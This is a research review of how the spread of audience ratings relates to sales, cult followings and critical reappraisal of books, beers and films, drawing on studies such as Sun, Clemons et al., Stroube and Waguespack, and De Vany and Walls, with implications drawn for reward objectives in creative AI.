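The best-selling book has rank 1, so a lower rank number means better sales. For a book that averages 3.5 stars, a standard deviation of ratings 0.1 higher goes with a rank number about 4% lower, relative to the book's rank at Barnes & Noble. For a book that averages 4.5 stars, the same increase goes with a rank number about 3% higher. The relationship changes direction at an average of about 4.1 stars, and 35% of the books fell below that.

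When Sun left this dependence on the average out of the analysis, neither the average nor the standard deviation had a detectable effect. Other researchers who looked for one overall effect of dispersion may have missed an effect for the same reason. The figure of 4.1 comes from fitting a straight line to data on books from one website, so it isn't a threshold that developers could apply to other ratings.

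Over the five months, the average rating on Amazon rose from 3.6 to 4.2 stars and the standard deviation fell from 1.4 to 1.0, while the average number of reviews per book fell from 110 to 101. Sun suspects that Amazon deleted reviews, especially unfavorable ones, so the estimates may partly reflect deletions rather than new readers' opinions. Deletions unrelated to sales would not bias the estimates, but they could be biased if Amazon deleted more bad reviews of the books it was promoting. Ratings at Barnes & Noble hardly changed and showed no significant effect. The sample also came from a bestseller list, so it probably excluded novels with only a few hundred devoted readers.

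### Craft beer and the top quarter of ratings

Clemons, Gao and Hitt (2006), in *When Online Reviews Meet Hyperdifferentiation*, studied small American breweries. They started from a case with two kinds of drinker and three beers. The first beer suits one kind of drinker perfectly and gets a 5 from them and a 0 from the others. The second beer gets the opposite ratings. The third is a compromise that everyone rates 2.5. All three have the same average, but nobody buys the compromise when the other two are available.

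The researchers combined ratings from the website Ratebeer with sales figures for 224 breweries, giving 484 yearly observations from 2001 to 2003. Sales grew by about 10% a year on average. The table shows how much faster a brewery grew, in percentage points, when one measure of its ratings was one standard deviation above average. The first two rows come from one analysis and the last two from another.

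| Measure of a brewery's ratings | Difference in yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Mean | +3.4 |
| Standard deviation | +3.0 |
| Average of the top quarter | +5.1 |
| Average of the bottom quarter | −1.9 (not significant) |

The average of the top quarter is an upper-tail average with *q* = 25%, so this is unusually direct evidence that such a score can track market success. Low ratings had no clear connection with growth.

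However, each analysis explained only 6 to 7% of the differences in growth. The sales figures were for whole breweries, and a brewery's ratings can vary widely if it makes one excellent beer and one poor one. Clemons and colleagues do not claim that the ratings caused the growth.

An enthusiast may drink two or three cases of a favorite beer in a year, while most readers buy a novel once. Clemons and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of book sales by Chevalier and Mayzlin found low ratings more influential than high ones. They attribute the contrast with beer partly to repeat purchases and partly to price, because drinkers pay a premium for a beer they love, whereas a mediocre bestseller costs about as much as a good one. Bad reviews may therefore hurt a book's sales.

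### Taste and faulty products

Some people give a pair of headphones a low rating because the bass is too strong, and others because the cord broke, but only the first complaint is about taste. Zimmermann, Herrmann and colleagues built a model that separates the two in *Decomposing the Variance of Consumer Ratings* (2018). In the model, buyers whose product fails give it the lowest rating. Shoppers can set those ratings aside, measure the spread of the others, and attribute the rest of the total variance to failures.

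Defective products alone can produce a wide spread of ratings. If 90% of buyers get a working copy and give it 5 stars, and 10% get a broken one and give it 1 star, the average is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 1.2, although everyone has the same taste. The same could happen with AI-written stories if researchers pooled ratings of many drafts written for one prompt. An occasional incoherent draft would widen the spread even if readers agreed about every draft.

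In the model, variance from taste raises the best price and lowers the number of buyers. Variance from failures lowers the price and, under realistic conditions, also the number of buyers. In one numerical example, two products have an average rating of 4. The second product has 50% more variance, but a much larger share of it comes from taste. The second product sells for 13% more and attracts over three times as many buyers, even though every buyer in the model dislikes risk. The paper is theoretical and includes no sales data.

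Zimmermann and colleagues disagree with Sun about whether variance from taste can ever increase the number of buyers. In Sun's model, when the seller chooses the price, demand rises with variance if the average rating is very low. Zimmermann and colleagues rule out such low averages by assuming that even the worst-matched buyer would get some enjoyment from the product if it were free. This assumption is more plausible for headphones than for novels, since a reader who spends several evenings on a novel and hates it might wish they had never received it.

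The distinction may also explain some of the conflicting results from sales data. For hotel bookings alone, Zimmermann and colleagues cite one study that linked variance to higher sales, one that linked it to lower sales and one that found no clear connection. A hotel can divide guests because some like its decor and others don't, or because half the rooms face a building site.

### What the scale allows

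Ratings have a top and a bottom, and this limits how far they can spread around a given mean. Let *a* be the lowest possible rating, *b* the highest, and *m* the mean. For any rating *r* on the scale, (*b* − *r*)(*r* − *a*) is zero or more, so its average over all ratings is too. Multiplying out this average gives

$$0\;\le\;(b-m)(m-a)-\text{variance}$$

The variance therefore cannot exceed (*b* − *m*)(*m* − *a*), and it reaches that limit only if every rating is at an end of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, only a film that averages 5.5 can reach the maximum standard deviation of 4.5. The highest possible standard deviation is 3.7 for a film that averages 8 and 2.8 for one that averages 9. Works with averages near the middle of the scale can therefore look more divisive. Shock has the maximum variance possible for its mean of 2.35, while Split has only 44% of its maximum.

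Sun compares the Amazon ratings of two novels and describes their averages as similar. *Breaking Dawn*, a novel in the *Twilight* series, had 5,132 ratings in May 2010, of which 48% were five stars and 21% were one star. For *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 79% were five stars and 5% were one star. The published counts, however, give averages of 3.6 for *Breaking Dawn* and 4.5 for *The Fellowship of the Ring*.

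| | *Breaking Dawn* | *The Fellowship of the Ring* |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.58 | 4.53 |
| Standard deviation | 1.62 | 1.06 |
| Largest possible standard deviation at that average | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| Share of the maximum | 85% | 83% |

*Breaking Dawn* has a much wider spread of ratings, but relative to what their averages allow, the two books' spreads are nearly equal. Readers still disagreed less about the book that four fifths of its raters gave full marks. But the comparison is a reason to compare spreads only among works with similar averages, as in the test proposed for the LAPIS paintings.

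### Raters who choose what they rate

Most public ratings come from people who chose the work. If only Shock's 15 admirers had read it, all its ratings would be 10 and its standard deviation would be 0, so the most divisive of the three stories would look universally loved on a ratings website.

The same book can also become more divisive as its audience grows. In Sun's model, the standard deviation of its ratings is proportional to D, the distance of the furthest buyer. If a book goes from reaching the nearest quarter of potential readers to the nearest half, the standard deviation doubles. Prizes can have a similar effect. *Status and consensus* (Stroube and Waguespack, 2024) cites research showing that readers' ratings of a book tend to fall after it wins a prestigious award, partly because the award attracts people with more conventional tastes.

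Zimmermann and colleagues cite evidence that people with extreme opinions are more likely to leave a rating. In the earlier example, a novel's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 10. If only the readers who would give it a 1, 2, 9 or 10 post their ratings, the standard deviation rises from 2.87 to 4.03, and readers seem to fall into two camps even though their opinions are spread evenly.

The beer ratings probably suffer less from this problem. The average reviewer had tried 45 beers in 12 styles, and reviewers rated beers in their favorite style only about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. Developers of reward models can avoid much of the problem by assigning outputs to annotators. But many of those annotators would never have chosen to read a given story, so its ratings will look more spread out than they would among people who would choose to read it.

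### Female leads and film ratings

Stroube and Waguespack studied how ratings vary with the audience. They collected 383 million IMDb ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of 4,012 films released in American cinemas between 1992 and 2018. The ratings came from users whose accounts gave their gender. About 29% of the films had a female lead.

The researchers compared films with female and male leads while controlling for genre, violence, sexual content, bad language, year and size of release, and type of studio. They also controlled for the mean rating when comparing standard deviations, because the scale limits how large the standard deviation can be at a given mean. Films with female leads had a mean rating 0.17 points lower and a standard deviation 0.047 higher. The difference in standard deviation is small, about a seventh of the amount by which standard deviations typically vary between films.

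| Difference for films with female leads | Men's ratings | Women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.273 | −0.060 |
| Standard deviation | +0.032 | +0.009 (not significant) |

Men and women rated the same films, so hidden differences in quality between films cannot explain why men marked down the films with female leads more than women did. Some of the extra spread in ratings must therefore come from the audience, and a film's spread would change if more women rated it.

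The 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters*, which replaced the male leads with women, is an extreme case. Its ratings had a standard deviation of 2.75, compared with an average of 1.85 for all the films. Men gave it 4.77 on average and women 7.05. Yet this gap accounts for at most 17% of the variance, so most of the disagreement was among men or among women. A gap of 2.28 points contributes most when the two groups are equally large, and even then it contributes only 2.28²/4 = 1.30 of the total variance of 7.56.

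Some of these ratings reflected politics rather than enjoyment. One reviewer called the film a five out of ten but gave it one star for what the reviewer saw as its gender politics. Another gave it the highest rating in response to perceived attacks by misogynists and racists. An upper-tail score would count the second rating as love for the film.

Stroube and Waguespack also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the lead's gender from other differences between films. They had a chatbot write 20 film plots without specifying anyone's gender, then randomly added a male or female lead and an experienced or inexperienced production team. Each of 804 American participants read four proposals, predicted how they would rate each film and said how likely they were to watch it.

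Among all participants, predicted ratings differed more for films with male leads. This reversed among those who said they would probably watch the film, whose predicted ratings differed more for films with female leads, as in the IMDb data. The participants were judging short summaries, but the experiment is good evidence that self-selection can make public ratings give a different picture of what divides people than a random sample would.

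The study also compared box-office revenue for films with mean ratings between 5 and 7.5. At the same mean, films with female leads received more ratings of 8 to 10 and more of 1 to 3 than films with male leads. Independent studios, which usually aim at narrower audiences, earned 13% more from films with female leads. Major studios earned 6% less from them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results fit the idea that strong admirers matter more to a seller with a niche audience. But the difference for independents was only just statistically significant, and the evidence for it weakened when Stroube and Waguespack included films with more extreme means. They also compared revenue by the lead's gender, not by how widely ratings were spread, so something else about these films may explain the difference.

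### What tops a ranking by dispersion

Stat Significant's ranking of MovieLens films, based on over 20 million ratings from 1995 to 2015, shows the combined effect of these sources of dispersion. Besides *Plan 9*, the most divisive films include two other low-budget cult films, *Pink Flamingos* and *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*. But they also include *Twilight*, *Transformers*, *Babe* and *The Passion of the Christ*, as well as horror films such as *The Blair Witch Project* and *The Texas Chain Saw Massacre*.

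These films have little in common artistically and probably divide viewers for different reasons. Stat Significant suggests that *Twilight* provoked people partly because it was impossible to avoid, and that some horror films became divisive when they reached viewers who don't normally watch horror. The second explanation fits Sun's model, since the films reached people whose tastes they suited less well. *The Passion of the Christ* may have divided viewers over its religious subject and its violence, and perhaps over its director, Mel Gibson.

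Family films also have widely spread ratings. Stat Significant suggests that children may love a film like *Ice Age: Continental Drift* while parents are frustrated at having to sit through it. If so, the cause is the opposite of self-selection, because the parents didn't choose the film for themselves. Such a film could be conventional and still have a high standard deviation.

Stat Significant also compared how dispersed ratings were across the labels that MovieLens users attach to films. Low-budget films had the most dispersed ratings, and films with labels such as "jesus" and "stupid" also had high dispersion. A generator rewarded only for dispersion might learn to choose provocative subjects or produce careless work, since both widen the spread of ratings. The ranking is descriptive and the article's explanations for it are guesses, but it shows that originality is only one of many things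 that can divide ratings.

### Experiments with divided reviews

Sales records cannot show what shoppers think when they see divided ratings, but experimenters can find out by showing people different sets of reviews and asking for their opinion of the product.

*Integrating Multiple Opinions* (West and Broniarczyk, 1998) reports four studies of how people respond when critics disagree. The response depended on a person's aspiration level, the standard he or she hopes the product will meet. People preferred products that critics agreed on when the critics' average rating was above this level, and products that critics disagreed on when it was below.

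Suppose a viewer wants a film worth at least a 7. A film that two critics both rate 6 will probably disappoint, while one rated 4 and 8 has the same average but might be good enough. Among films that average 8, one with two 8s is the safer choice, because a film rated 6 and 10 might fall short. This viewer is choosing by something close to the threshold score described earlier.

*Why Is the Crowd Divided?* (He and Bond, 2015) proposes that shoppers attribute divided ratings to either the product or the reviewers. In four experiments, participants saw distributions of online ratings and tolerated dispersion better for types of products on which people's tastes differ than for those on which tastes are similar. How participants explained the disagreement accounted for this difference. A shopper might blame split ratings of a phone charger on faulty chargers but attribute split ratings of a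 painting to the reviewers' different tastes.

Zimmermann and colleagues draw the same distinction between taste and product failure, although He and Bond studied shoppers' beliefs, which may be wrong. A publisher could therefore make divided ratings less harmful by explaining them. For example, a note that readers disagree about an experimental novel's lack of punctuation would give shoppers a reason to consider their own tastes instead of worrying about quality.

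People may also be drawn to a divisive product because others dislike it. Rozenkrants, Wheeler and Shiv (2017) argue that people sometimes prefer polarizing products because choosing one lets them express who they are. Sun cites research on a large Chinese social network, where users generally preferred to diverge from the most popular choice, even among their friends. Stat Significant suggests that *Plan 9* and other low-budget cult films may appeal to people partly because mainstream audiences don't enjoy them.

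If that is right, readers' ratings depend on each other. Some of Split's admirers might value it less if the other 60 readers came to love it too. None of the scoring rules discussed so far allows for this, since they all treat a reader's enjoyment as depending only on that reader and the work.

Results on disagreement are mixed, even for films. Sun cites one study in which people choosing between two films with given ratings preferred the one whose ratings varied more, and an older study in which consumers marked down a product's average when critics disagreed. Both results are consistent with West and Broniarczyk's, because people could prefer more or less disagreement depending on how the averages compared with what they hoped for.

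### What buyers' choices can establish

The book data and West and Broniarczyk's experiments both show that disagreement helps a product with a modest average rating and hurts one with a high average. The finding is more credible because the methods are so different, but the two studies support different explanations. In Sun's model, shoppers are neutral about risk and know their own tastes, so they use the spread of ratings to judge whether a book suits them. In West and Broniarczyk's account, people gamble on a divisive product when a safe one would fall short of what they want. Sales data cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the same shopper will buy the same book.

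The explanations have different consequences for the reader. Someone who recognizes their own taste in the favorable reviews will probably enjoy the book, while someone who buys it as a gamble may well dislike it. Both purchases improve the sales rank, so researchers who wanted to know whether dispersion helps readers find books they love would have to ask buyers what they thought afterward.

Sales records and consumer experiments don't measure artistic merit. People buy a novel before they have read it, and participants in an experiment may be judging only a chart of ratings. *Twilight* and *Transformers* did well at the box office while dividing their audiences, so division needn't prevent commercial success, but this doesn't establish whether they are good films. Ratings record how much people like a work, and a viewer can like *Plan 9* while agreeing that it is badly made. Critics' judgments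 over several decades are closer to a measure of merit, though they too depend on who is judging.

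## Whether divided ratings foretell cult status or later reappraisal

Some works find their audience only long after release. If early disagreement made this more likely, a wide spread of ratings would contain information that the average leaves out, and developers would have another reason to protect works like Split. Most of the evidence concerns films and novels that are already famous, which limits what it can show.

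### Cult status and reappraisal

The term "cult film" came into use in the 1970s for underground films and their midnight screenings. Most definitions start from the audience, whose members see the film repeatedly, quote its dialogue and join in at screenings. Narrow definitions also require that the film be obscure or transgressive and that mainstream audiences shun it, while broad ones include studio productions, especially box-office failures. The critic Danny Peary, who profiled 100 cult films in 1981, described them as films that segments of the audience had come to love and champion.

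Cult status doesn't require divided ratings. A film that 2,000 people adore and hardly anyone else has seen can have a cult following even though its ratings barely vary. A film can also split its viewers evenly without making any of them want to see it again.

Reappraisal is a lasting rise in a work's critical standing long after release. It depends on critics, curators and teachers more than on fans, and it shows up in polls, registries and course lists. A film can gain either a cult following or a reappraisal without the other.

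### Three films

Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* divided critics when it opened in 1968. Pauline Kael called it "a monumentally unimaginative movie", while Penelope Gilliatt praised it in the *New Yorker*. In 1991 the Library of Congress added it to the National Film Registry, its list of significant American films, and in 2022 the directors polled by the magazine *Sight and Sound* voted it the greatest film of all time. This history fits the idea that divided reviews are an early sign of importance, but the film was also a box-office success by a famous director, so critics had other reasons to keep returning to it.

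*Peeping Tom* (1960), Michael Powell's film about a man who films women as he murders them, had almost no defenders among British reviewers. One suggested flushing it down a sewer. The distributor soon withdrew it, and Powell's career in Britain never recovered. Martin Scorsese helped bring the film back to cinemas at the end of the 1970s, and in 1999 a British Film Institute poll ranked it the 78th-best British film of the century. A search for divided reviews in 1960 would have missed the film, because its first reviewers largely agreed.

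*Plan 9 from Outer Space* gained a cult following without a reappraisal. According to Stat Significant, the Medved brothers left it out of their 1978 book on the 50 worst films, which invited readers to send in nominations. Many readers, including the critic Roger Ebert, wrote to protest. The brothers found a rare print and gave *Plan 9* the title of worst film in their next book, and theaters then began showing it regularly at midnight. The fans who came enjoyed how bad it was and did not claim that critics had misjudged Ed Wood's directing.

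The film's ratings may therefore be widely spread because of its cult following. The MovieLens ratings date from 1995 onward, at least 36 years after the film's release and well after the Medveds made it famous. Suppose 100 viewers had all rated such a film 2 out of 10 when it was new, for a standard deviation of 0. If 40 later viewers found it funny and rated it 10, the standard deviation would rise to 3.6. A researcher who saw only the later figure might conclude that the film had divided people from the start.

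Stat Significant's *What Are the Best "Bad" Movies?* looks for other films of this kind. It counts a film as bad if its average online rating is below 5 out of 10, and measures lasting interest by comparing visits to the film's Wikipedia page with the average for films released the same year. *Plan 9*, Tommy Wiseau's *The Room* and *The Conqueror*, in which John Wayne plays Genghis Khan, all stand out. But Wikipedia visits measure curiosity rather than devotion, and people may look up *The Conqueror* because it was shot downwind of a nuclear test site.

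The article's final ranking averages each film's place by Wikipedia traffic and its place by rating variance. Because variance is part of how the article identifies the best bad films, the ranking can't test whether variance predicts a following. The article also raises the question of why anyone would give *The Room* a low rating, since people watch it because it is terrible. One answer is that some viewers rate the craft and others rate how much they enjoyed watching it, so two friends who agree completely about the film could still give it a 1 and a 10.

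### References from later films

Researchers have measured the lasting importance of thousands of films by counting how often later films refer to them. IMDb users record these references, which range from a quoted line to a full parody. In *Cross-evaluation of metrics to estimate the significance of creative works*, Wasserman, Zeng and Amaral (2015) tested whether such counts could identify the films in the National Film Registry. They studied 15,425 American films, according to Northwestern University's *Data analysis trumps critics, wisdom of crowds and number of awards*. *Leading by the nodes*, a survey of research on film networks, explains that they left out films from other countries because IMDb's records of references strongly favor American films.

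According to Boothby's (2017) class handout on the study, the measures compared included Roger Ebert's ratings, combined critics' scores from Metacritic, IMDb users' ratings, the total number of references to a film, and "long-gap" references, which come from films released many years later. References from films released at least 25 years later were the best predictor. The timing matters because new releases refer most often to films only one or two years old, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *National Film Registry*, and much of that attention soon fades. References to films in the registry were most frequent when the films were 20 to 25 years old.

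The news service VOA reported that the long-gap count was over 91% accurate and that critics' judgments, Oscars and box-office figures were far less accurate. The Library of Congress adds 25 films a year to the registry and had chosen 625 by mid-2014, at most 4% of the films in the study. Predicting that no film would ever enter the registry would have been right at least 96% of the time, so 91% is impressive only if the calculation gives registry films and other films equal weight. Wasserman and colleagues also claim less about critics than VOA reported, saying that the count identifies registry films far better than one expert's rating but only "at least as well" as the combined rating of many experts.

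One case suggests that a high count can precede official recognition. *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* disappointed at the box office in 1971. It had 52 long-gap references in the study, the 37th-highest count, but wasn't in the registry. The Library of Congress added it six months after the researchers submitted their paper. But weak ticket sales don't show that the people who saw it in 1971 were divided.

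Nobody can calculate the count until a film is 25 years old, even if it works perfectly, and it is unclear what the count measures. Boothby asks what the method adds if its credibility depends on matching a list that already exists. The National Film Registry is for films of cultural, historical or aesthetic significance, so a film can qualify because of its cult following. *The Rocky Horror Picture Show* and *Pink Flamingos*, two of the most divisive films in the MovieLens ranking, entered the registry in 2005 and 2021.

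Spitz and Horvát (2014), in *Measuring Long-Term Impact Based on Network Centrality*, used references among more than 40,000 films from around the world to compute several scores, which they combined into one ranking. One score divides credit among all the films that a film refers to, so a passing mention in a parody that refers to many films counts for little. Another adds up the years between a film and each later film that refers to it, so references made 2 and 30 years after release are worth 32, while two references in the first year are worth only 2. Further scores credit a film for indirect influence and for starting an influential series.

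The resulting "milestones" resembled the lists of the American and British film institutes far more than a random list would. Most of the milestones had won no awards around the time of their release. The top 50 had IMDb ratings ranging from 6.0 to 9.2, and two of the top ten averaged less than 7. Spitz and Horvát found no direct correlation between the milestone ranking and a ranking by IMDb rating.

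However, all but one of the milestones had ratings above the IMDb average of 6.1, so ratings have some relevance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cultural Memes and Application to Massive Movie Data* (2019) found that films that helped to spread new elements had somewhat higher IMDb ratings than films that did not, averaging 6.92 against 6.56. The gap was wider on Rotten Tomatoes, which reflects critics' opinions, at 7.07 to 5.96. The number of IMDb votes hardly differed between the two groups.

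These studies also depend on IMDb users noticing the references. *Identification of key films and personalities in the history of cinema* points out that artistic works, unlike scientific papers, don't list their influences, so people have to infer them. Users are more likely to spot a reference to a film they already know, which gives famous films an advantage. Spoofs also count as references, and a notoriously bad film may attract many of them.

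These comparisons show that an average rating can be a poor guide to lasting influence. Their biggest gap for the question of polarizing works is that they leave out the spread of ratings. A milestone averaging 6.9 might have split its viewers, or nearly all of them might have found it fairly good.

### Goodreads ratings and the literary canon

Researchers at Aarhus University have compared literary standing with the spread of ratings on Goodreads, where readers rate books from 1 to 5 stars. *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization* (Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp, 2025) covers 7,939 English-language novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000, and classes 591 of them as canonical. A novel qualified if it appeared in the Penguin Classics series or on the longlist for a Pulitzer Prize or National Book Award. It also qualified if its author appeared in the Norton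 literary anthology or among the most assigned authors on English courses, so a famous novelist's minor books count as canonical too.

Ratings of the canonical novels had a higher standard deviation than those of the other novels and were more evenly distributed across the five possible ratings. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), although with thousands of novels even a small difference can be significant. Canonical novels also had more ratings than the others, but their average rating was no higher.

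These novels cannot be identified from their average ratings alone. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 3.75 from 124,536 ratings for James Joyce's *Ulysses*, one of the most studied novels in English. That is close to the mean of 3.77 for the novels in the 2025 study. Feldkamp and colleagues compared 14 signs of literary quality across more than 9,000 novels and found that works favored by experts tended to score lower on Goodreads, while those longlisted for awards tended to score higher. They conclude that readers and institutions recognize roughly two kinds of quality, one canonical and one popular.

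*The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature*, a related study from Aarhus University, looked at just over 2,000 novels with middling average ratings. It reports that about 30% of them were important by other criteria, such as being classics or set texts. Among these important novels, the ones with more ratings also had more disagreement among readers, but this was not true of the rest.

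The university takes this as a sign that books with divided ratings matter to readers. Its examples include *Ulysses*, *Lolita* and *The Sound and the Fury*, but also Ayn Rand's *The Fountainhead* and the religious thriller *Left Behind*, which it says divide people over politics and ideology. Judging how informative a middling average is would also require knowing the share of important books among novels with high or low averages.

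Canonical status could itself cause the disagreement. Teachers assign canonical novels to students who would not have chosen them, and other people read them out of duty. Bizzoni and colleagues raise this possibility, which fits the fall in ratings that tends to follow a literary prize. If a difficult novel enters the canon because critics admire it, its ratings will spread out afterward as reluctant readers arrive. In the study of middling averages, the important novels had more readers, which fits this explanation equally well.

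Differences in average rating could also explain part of the gap. Among the 7,939 novels, ratings varied less when the average was higher (a correlation of −0.54), partly because a five-star scale leaves little room above a high average. Bizzoni and colleagues compared canonical novels with others without matching them by average rating.

Their analysis of the texts offers some evidence that the writing matters as well as the reputation. They measured how unpredictable the prose is with a language model trained on data that excluded these novels. Less predictable novels had more widely spread ratings, with a correlation of 0.13 overall and 0.26 within the canon, where reputation varies less. Results were similar or stronger for novels published since 1950, so old-fashioned language isn't the whole explanation. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how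 novels rank by spread. Novels with a high proportion of passive verbs, another sign of difficulty, had lower average ratings and fewer ratings, but not more disagreement.

### Forgotten works and late ratings

These ratings come from Goodreads, which opened in 2007, seven years after the newest novel in the study was published and more than a century after the oldest. The researchers collected them in 2024. Unlike readers in 1922, a reader who opens *Ulysses* today knows that it is supposed to be a masterpiece, and this may prompt either a respectful 5 or a resentful 1.

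*Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) shows how much such knowledge may matter. Participants read short extracts from novels without knowing who wrote them and rated how literary each one was. They rated two thrillers higher, and two literary novels much lower, than Dutch readers had in an earlier survey. The gap in ratings between male and female authors was also smaller. The extracts complicate the comparison because they draw attention to style, whereas the survey asked about whole novels, including their plots.

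The other problem is that forgotten works drop out of the record. The 7,939 novels come from a collection that favored books held by many libraries, so a divisive first novel from 1931 that no library kept isn't in it. In film history, too, people retell the story of *Peeping Tom* because critics changed their minds, but not those of all the other films that reviewers hated in 1960.

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 new films divide their viewers, and that 5% of the divisive films and 1% of the others eventually gain a cult:

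| | Divisive films | Other films |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Gain a cult | 50 | 90 |
| Gain no cult | 950 | 8,910 |
| No cult, but still remembered (2%) | 19 | 178 |
| Share with a cult, among all films | 5% | 1% |
| Share with a cult, among remembered films | 72% | 34% |

Divisive films are five times as likely as other films to gain a cult following. Despite this strong effect, only 1 in 20 divisive films gains one, and most of the cult films (90 of 140) did not divide viewers at first.

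The last two rows assume that people remember every cult film but only one in 50 of the rest. A historian who studied only remembered films would find that 72% of the divisive ones had a cult following, and might conclude that division is a far more reliable sign of a following than it is. The historian would also underestimate how much division changes the odds, because 72% is only about twice the other group's 34%.

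### A study that starts at release

A better study would begin with every novel or film released in a certain period, including those that soon disappeared. Researchers would record only the ratings from the first few months. Decades later, they would count which works had gained a cult following and which had risen in critical standing, using definitions set at the start. For films, regular repertory screenings and repeat viewing could indicate a cult following. To identify reappraisal, researchers would compare later polls and reviews with the first reviews, because a film that critics always admired hasn't been reappraised.

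The analysis would then test whether dispersion adds anything to what the other early information predicts. If *p* is a work's chance of gaining a cult, a simple model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,s+c\,m+d\log n+g$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the early ratings, *m* their mean, *n* their number, and *g* an adjustment for genre. If *b* is positive, among works of the same genre with the same mean and the same number of ratings, the more divisive ones were more likely to gain a cult following. Researchers would fit a separate model for reappraisal, since the result might differ.

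At a fixed mean, a wider spread means more high ratings and more low ones, so a positive *b* would not show which of them matters. Replacing *s* with the share of readers who gave a 9 or 10 and the share who gave a 1 or 2 would help to separate them. If only the high ratings predict a cult following, developers could use an upper-tail score and ignore the low ratings. If the low ratings also predict one, hostility itself may help a following to form. Some fans, for example, may like a film partly because other people can't stand it.

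The early raters should be a random group of people who agreed to read or watch whatever the researchers assigned, because people who choose a work themselves mostly expect to like it. Each person should rate many works, so that researchers can correct for harsh and generous raters.

Cult status is rare, so the study would have to be large. If 5% of divisive works and 1% of others gained it, researchers would need about 280 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 2% and 1%, they would need about 2,300 of each, and more still to allow for genre.

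Researchers could already run a rough test with MovieLens, which has stored the date of each rating since the mid-1990s. They could take films released between 1996 and 2001, keep only the ratings from each film's first year, and compare them with the films' reputations today. The early users were self-selected, and many obscure films would have too few ratings to use. For novels, Bizzoni and colleagues call for studies of how Goodreads ratings change over time, but the oldest novels that Goodreads users could rate on release are only 19 years old. That may be too short a period, since the Medveds named *Plan 9* the worst film ever made 21 years after its release.

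## What the economics of hits implies for creative AI objectives

A reappraisal can take decades, but a studio usually learns within weeks whether a film has found an audience. Economists have used sales data to study how unequal success is and how hard it is to predict. Their results often favor risky projects over dependable ones, but the risk they describe is mostly uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. A film that might flop won't necessarily divide its viewers, so these results may not be a reason to train creative models toward works like Split.

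### Film revenue

*Uncertainty in the Movie Industry* (De Vany and Walls, 1999) analyzed the United States and Canadian box-office revenue of 2,015 films released between 1984 and 1996. In 1982–84 dollars, the films earned a mean of $17.0 million and a median of $6.9 million. A few hits raised the mean so much that about 71% of the films earned less than it.

For films that earned at least $40 million, they fitted a curve called a Pareto distribution. With *x* in millions of dollars, the share of these films that earned more than *x* is

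$$P(\text{revenue}>x)=\left(\frac{40}{x}\right)^{1.91}$$

About 27% of the films that reach $40 million also reach $80 million, and 27% of those reach $160 million. The share stays the same at each doubling, whereas under a bell curve it would shrink rapidly. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Its exponent is below 2, so its variance is infinite, and the variance of a sample tends to keep growing as more films come out.

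A few films earn a large share of the money whether or not the variance of earnings is infinite, and the claim of infinite variance is less secure. De Vany and Walls say that only about 8% of films earn more than $40 million, so their exponent comes from roughly 160 films. That implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true exponent could easily be above 2, which would make the variance finite. For films without stars, their estimate was 2.26. Walls (2005) later estimated film earnings using a different curve, the stretched exponential, which has finite variance.

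De Vany and Walls estimated each film's profit as half its box-office revenue minus its production budget, which leaves out advertising, foreign sales and video. The median film lost $3.8 million, and a film had to do better than 78% of the others to break even. Films with stars had a median revenue of $32.5 million, compared with $4.9 million for the rest, but they also cost more. The median film with a star grossed 1.36 times its budget but needed about twice its budget to break even. A model based on stars, sequels, genre, age rating and year explained only 12% of the variation in profit.

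They conclude that risk is desirable and that studios should look for films with a large upside. A studio can follow this advice without liking risk. Suppose every film costs $10 million. A steady film always returns $20 million, while a risky one has a 10% chance of returning $300 million and otherwise returns nothing. Ten risky films return $300 million on average, and ten steady ones return $200 million. The risky films are better only because their mean return is higher. Even so, a studio that makes ten risky films has a 35% chance of having no hit, and one that can afford only a single film will probably lose its money.

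Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people enjoyed a film, because a ticket counts the same whether the viewer loves the film or walks out. In the invented example, suppose readers buy every story they would rate 6 or higher. Safe sells 100 copies, Split 40 and Shock 15, so the biggest hit is the story that nobody loves. A divisive film can still become a blockbuster, since it needs only part of the public to see it. But De Vany and Walls had no audience ratings, so their data can't show how many hits divided viewers.

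### Nobody knows

The screenwriter William Goldman wrote of the film business that "nobody knows anything". The economist Richard Caves extended this to creative industries in general as the "nobody knows" principle, which, according to Harvard Magazine's *Film Flopology*, refers to the unknown demand for any particular film, CD or book. According to a review of Caves's book on the Complete Review website, 80% of albums and 85% of singles do not recover their costs.

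Caves (2003), in *Contracts Between Art and Commerce*, adds that all costs in these industries are sunk, so a producer can't get the money back if the work fails. This helps explain the use of option contracts, which let a company wait for more information before committing to the next stage of a project. For instance, a studio might pay for a script and decide later whether to film it.

Success is so hard to predict partly because people influence each other. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with an online experiment called Music Lab. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers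 randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. Songs appeared in random order in the first run and were ranked by downloads in the second. In both runs, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among participants who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group.

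Both effects were larger in the second run. The ranking may not be the only reason, because 74% of participants in the second run were female, compared with 36% in the first. However, random assignment keeps this difference from biasing comparisons within each run. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with a different pool of participants.

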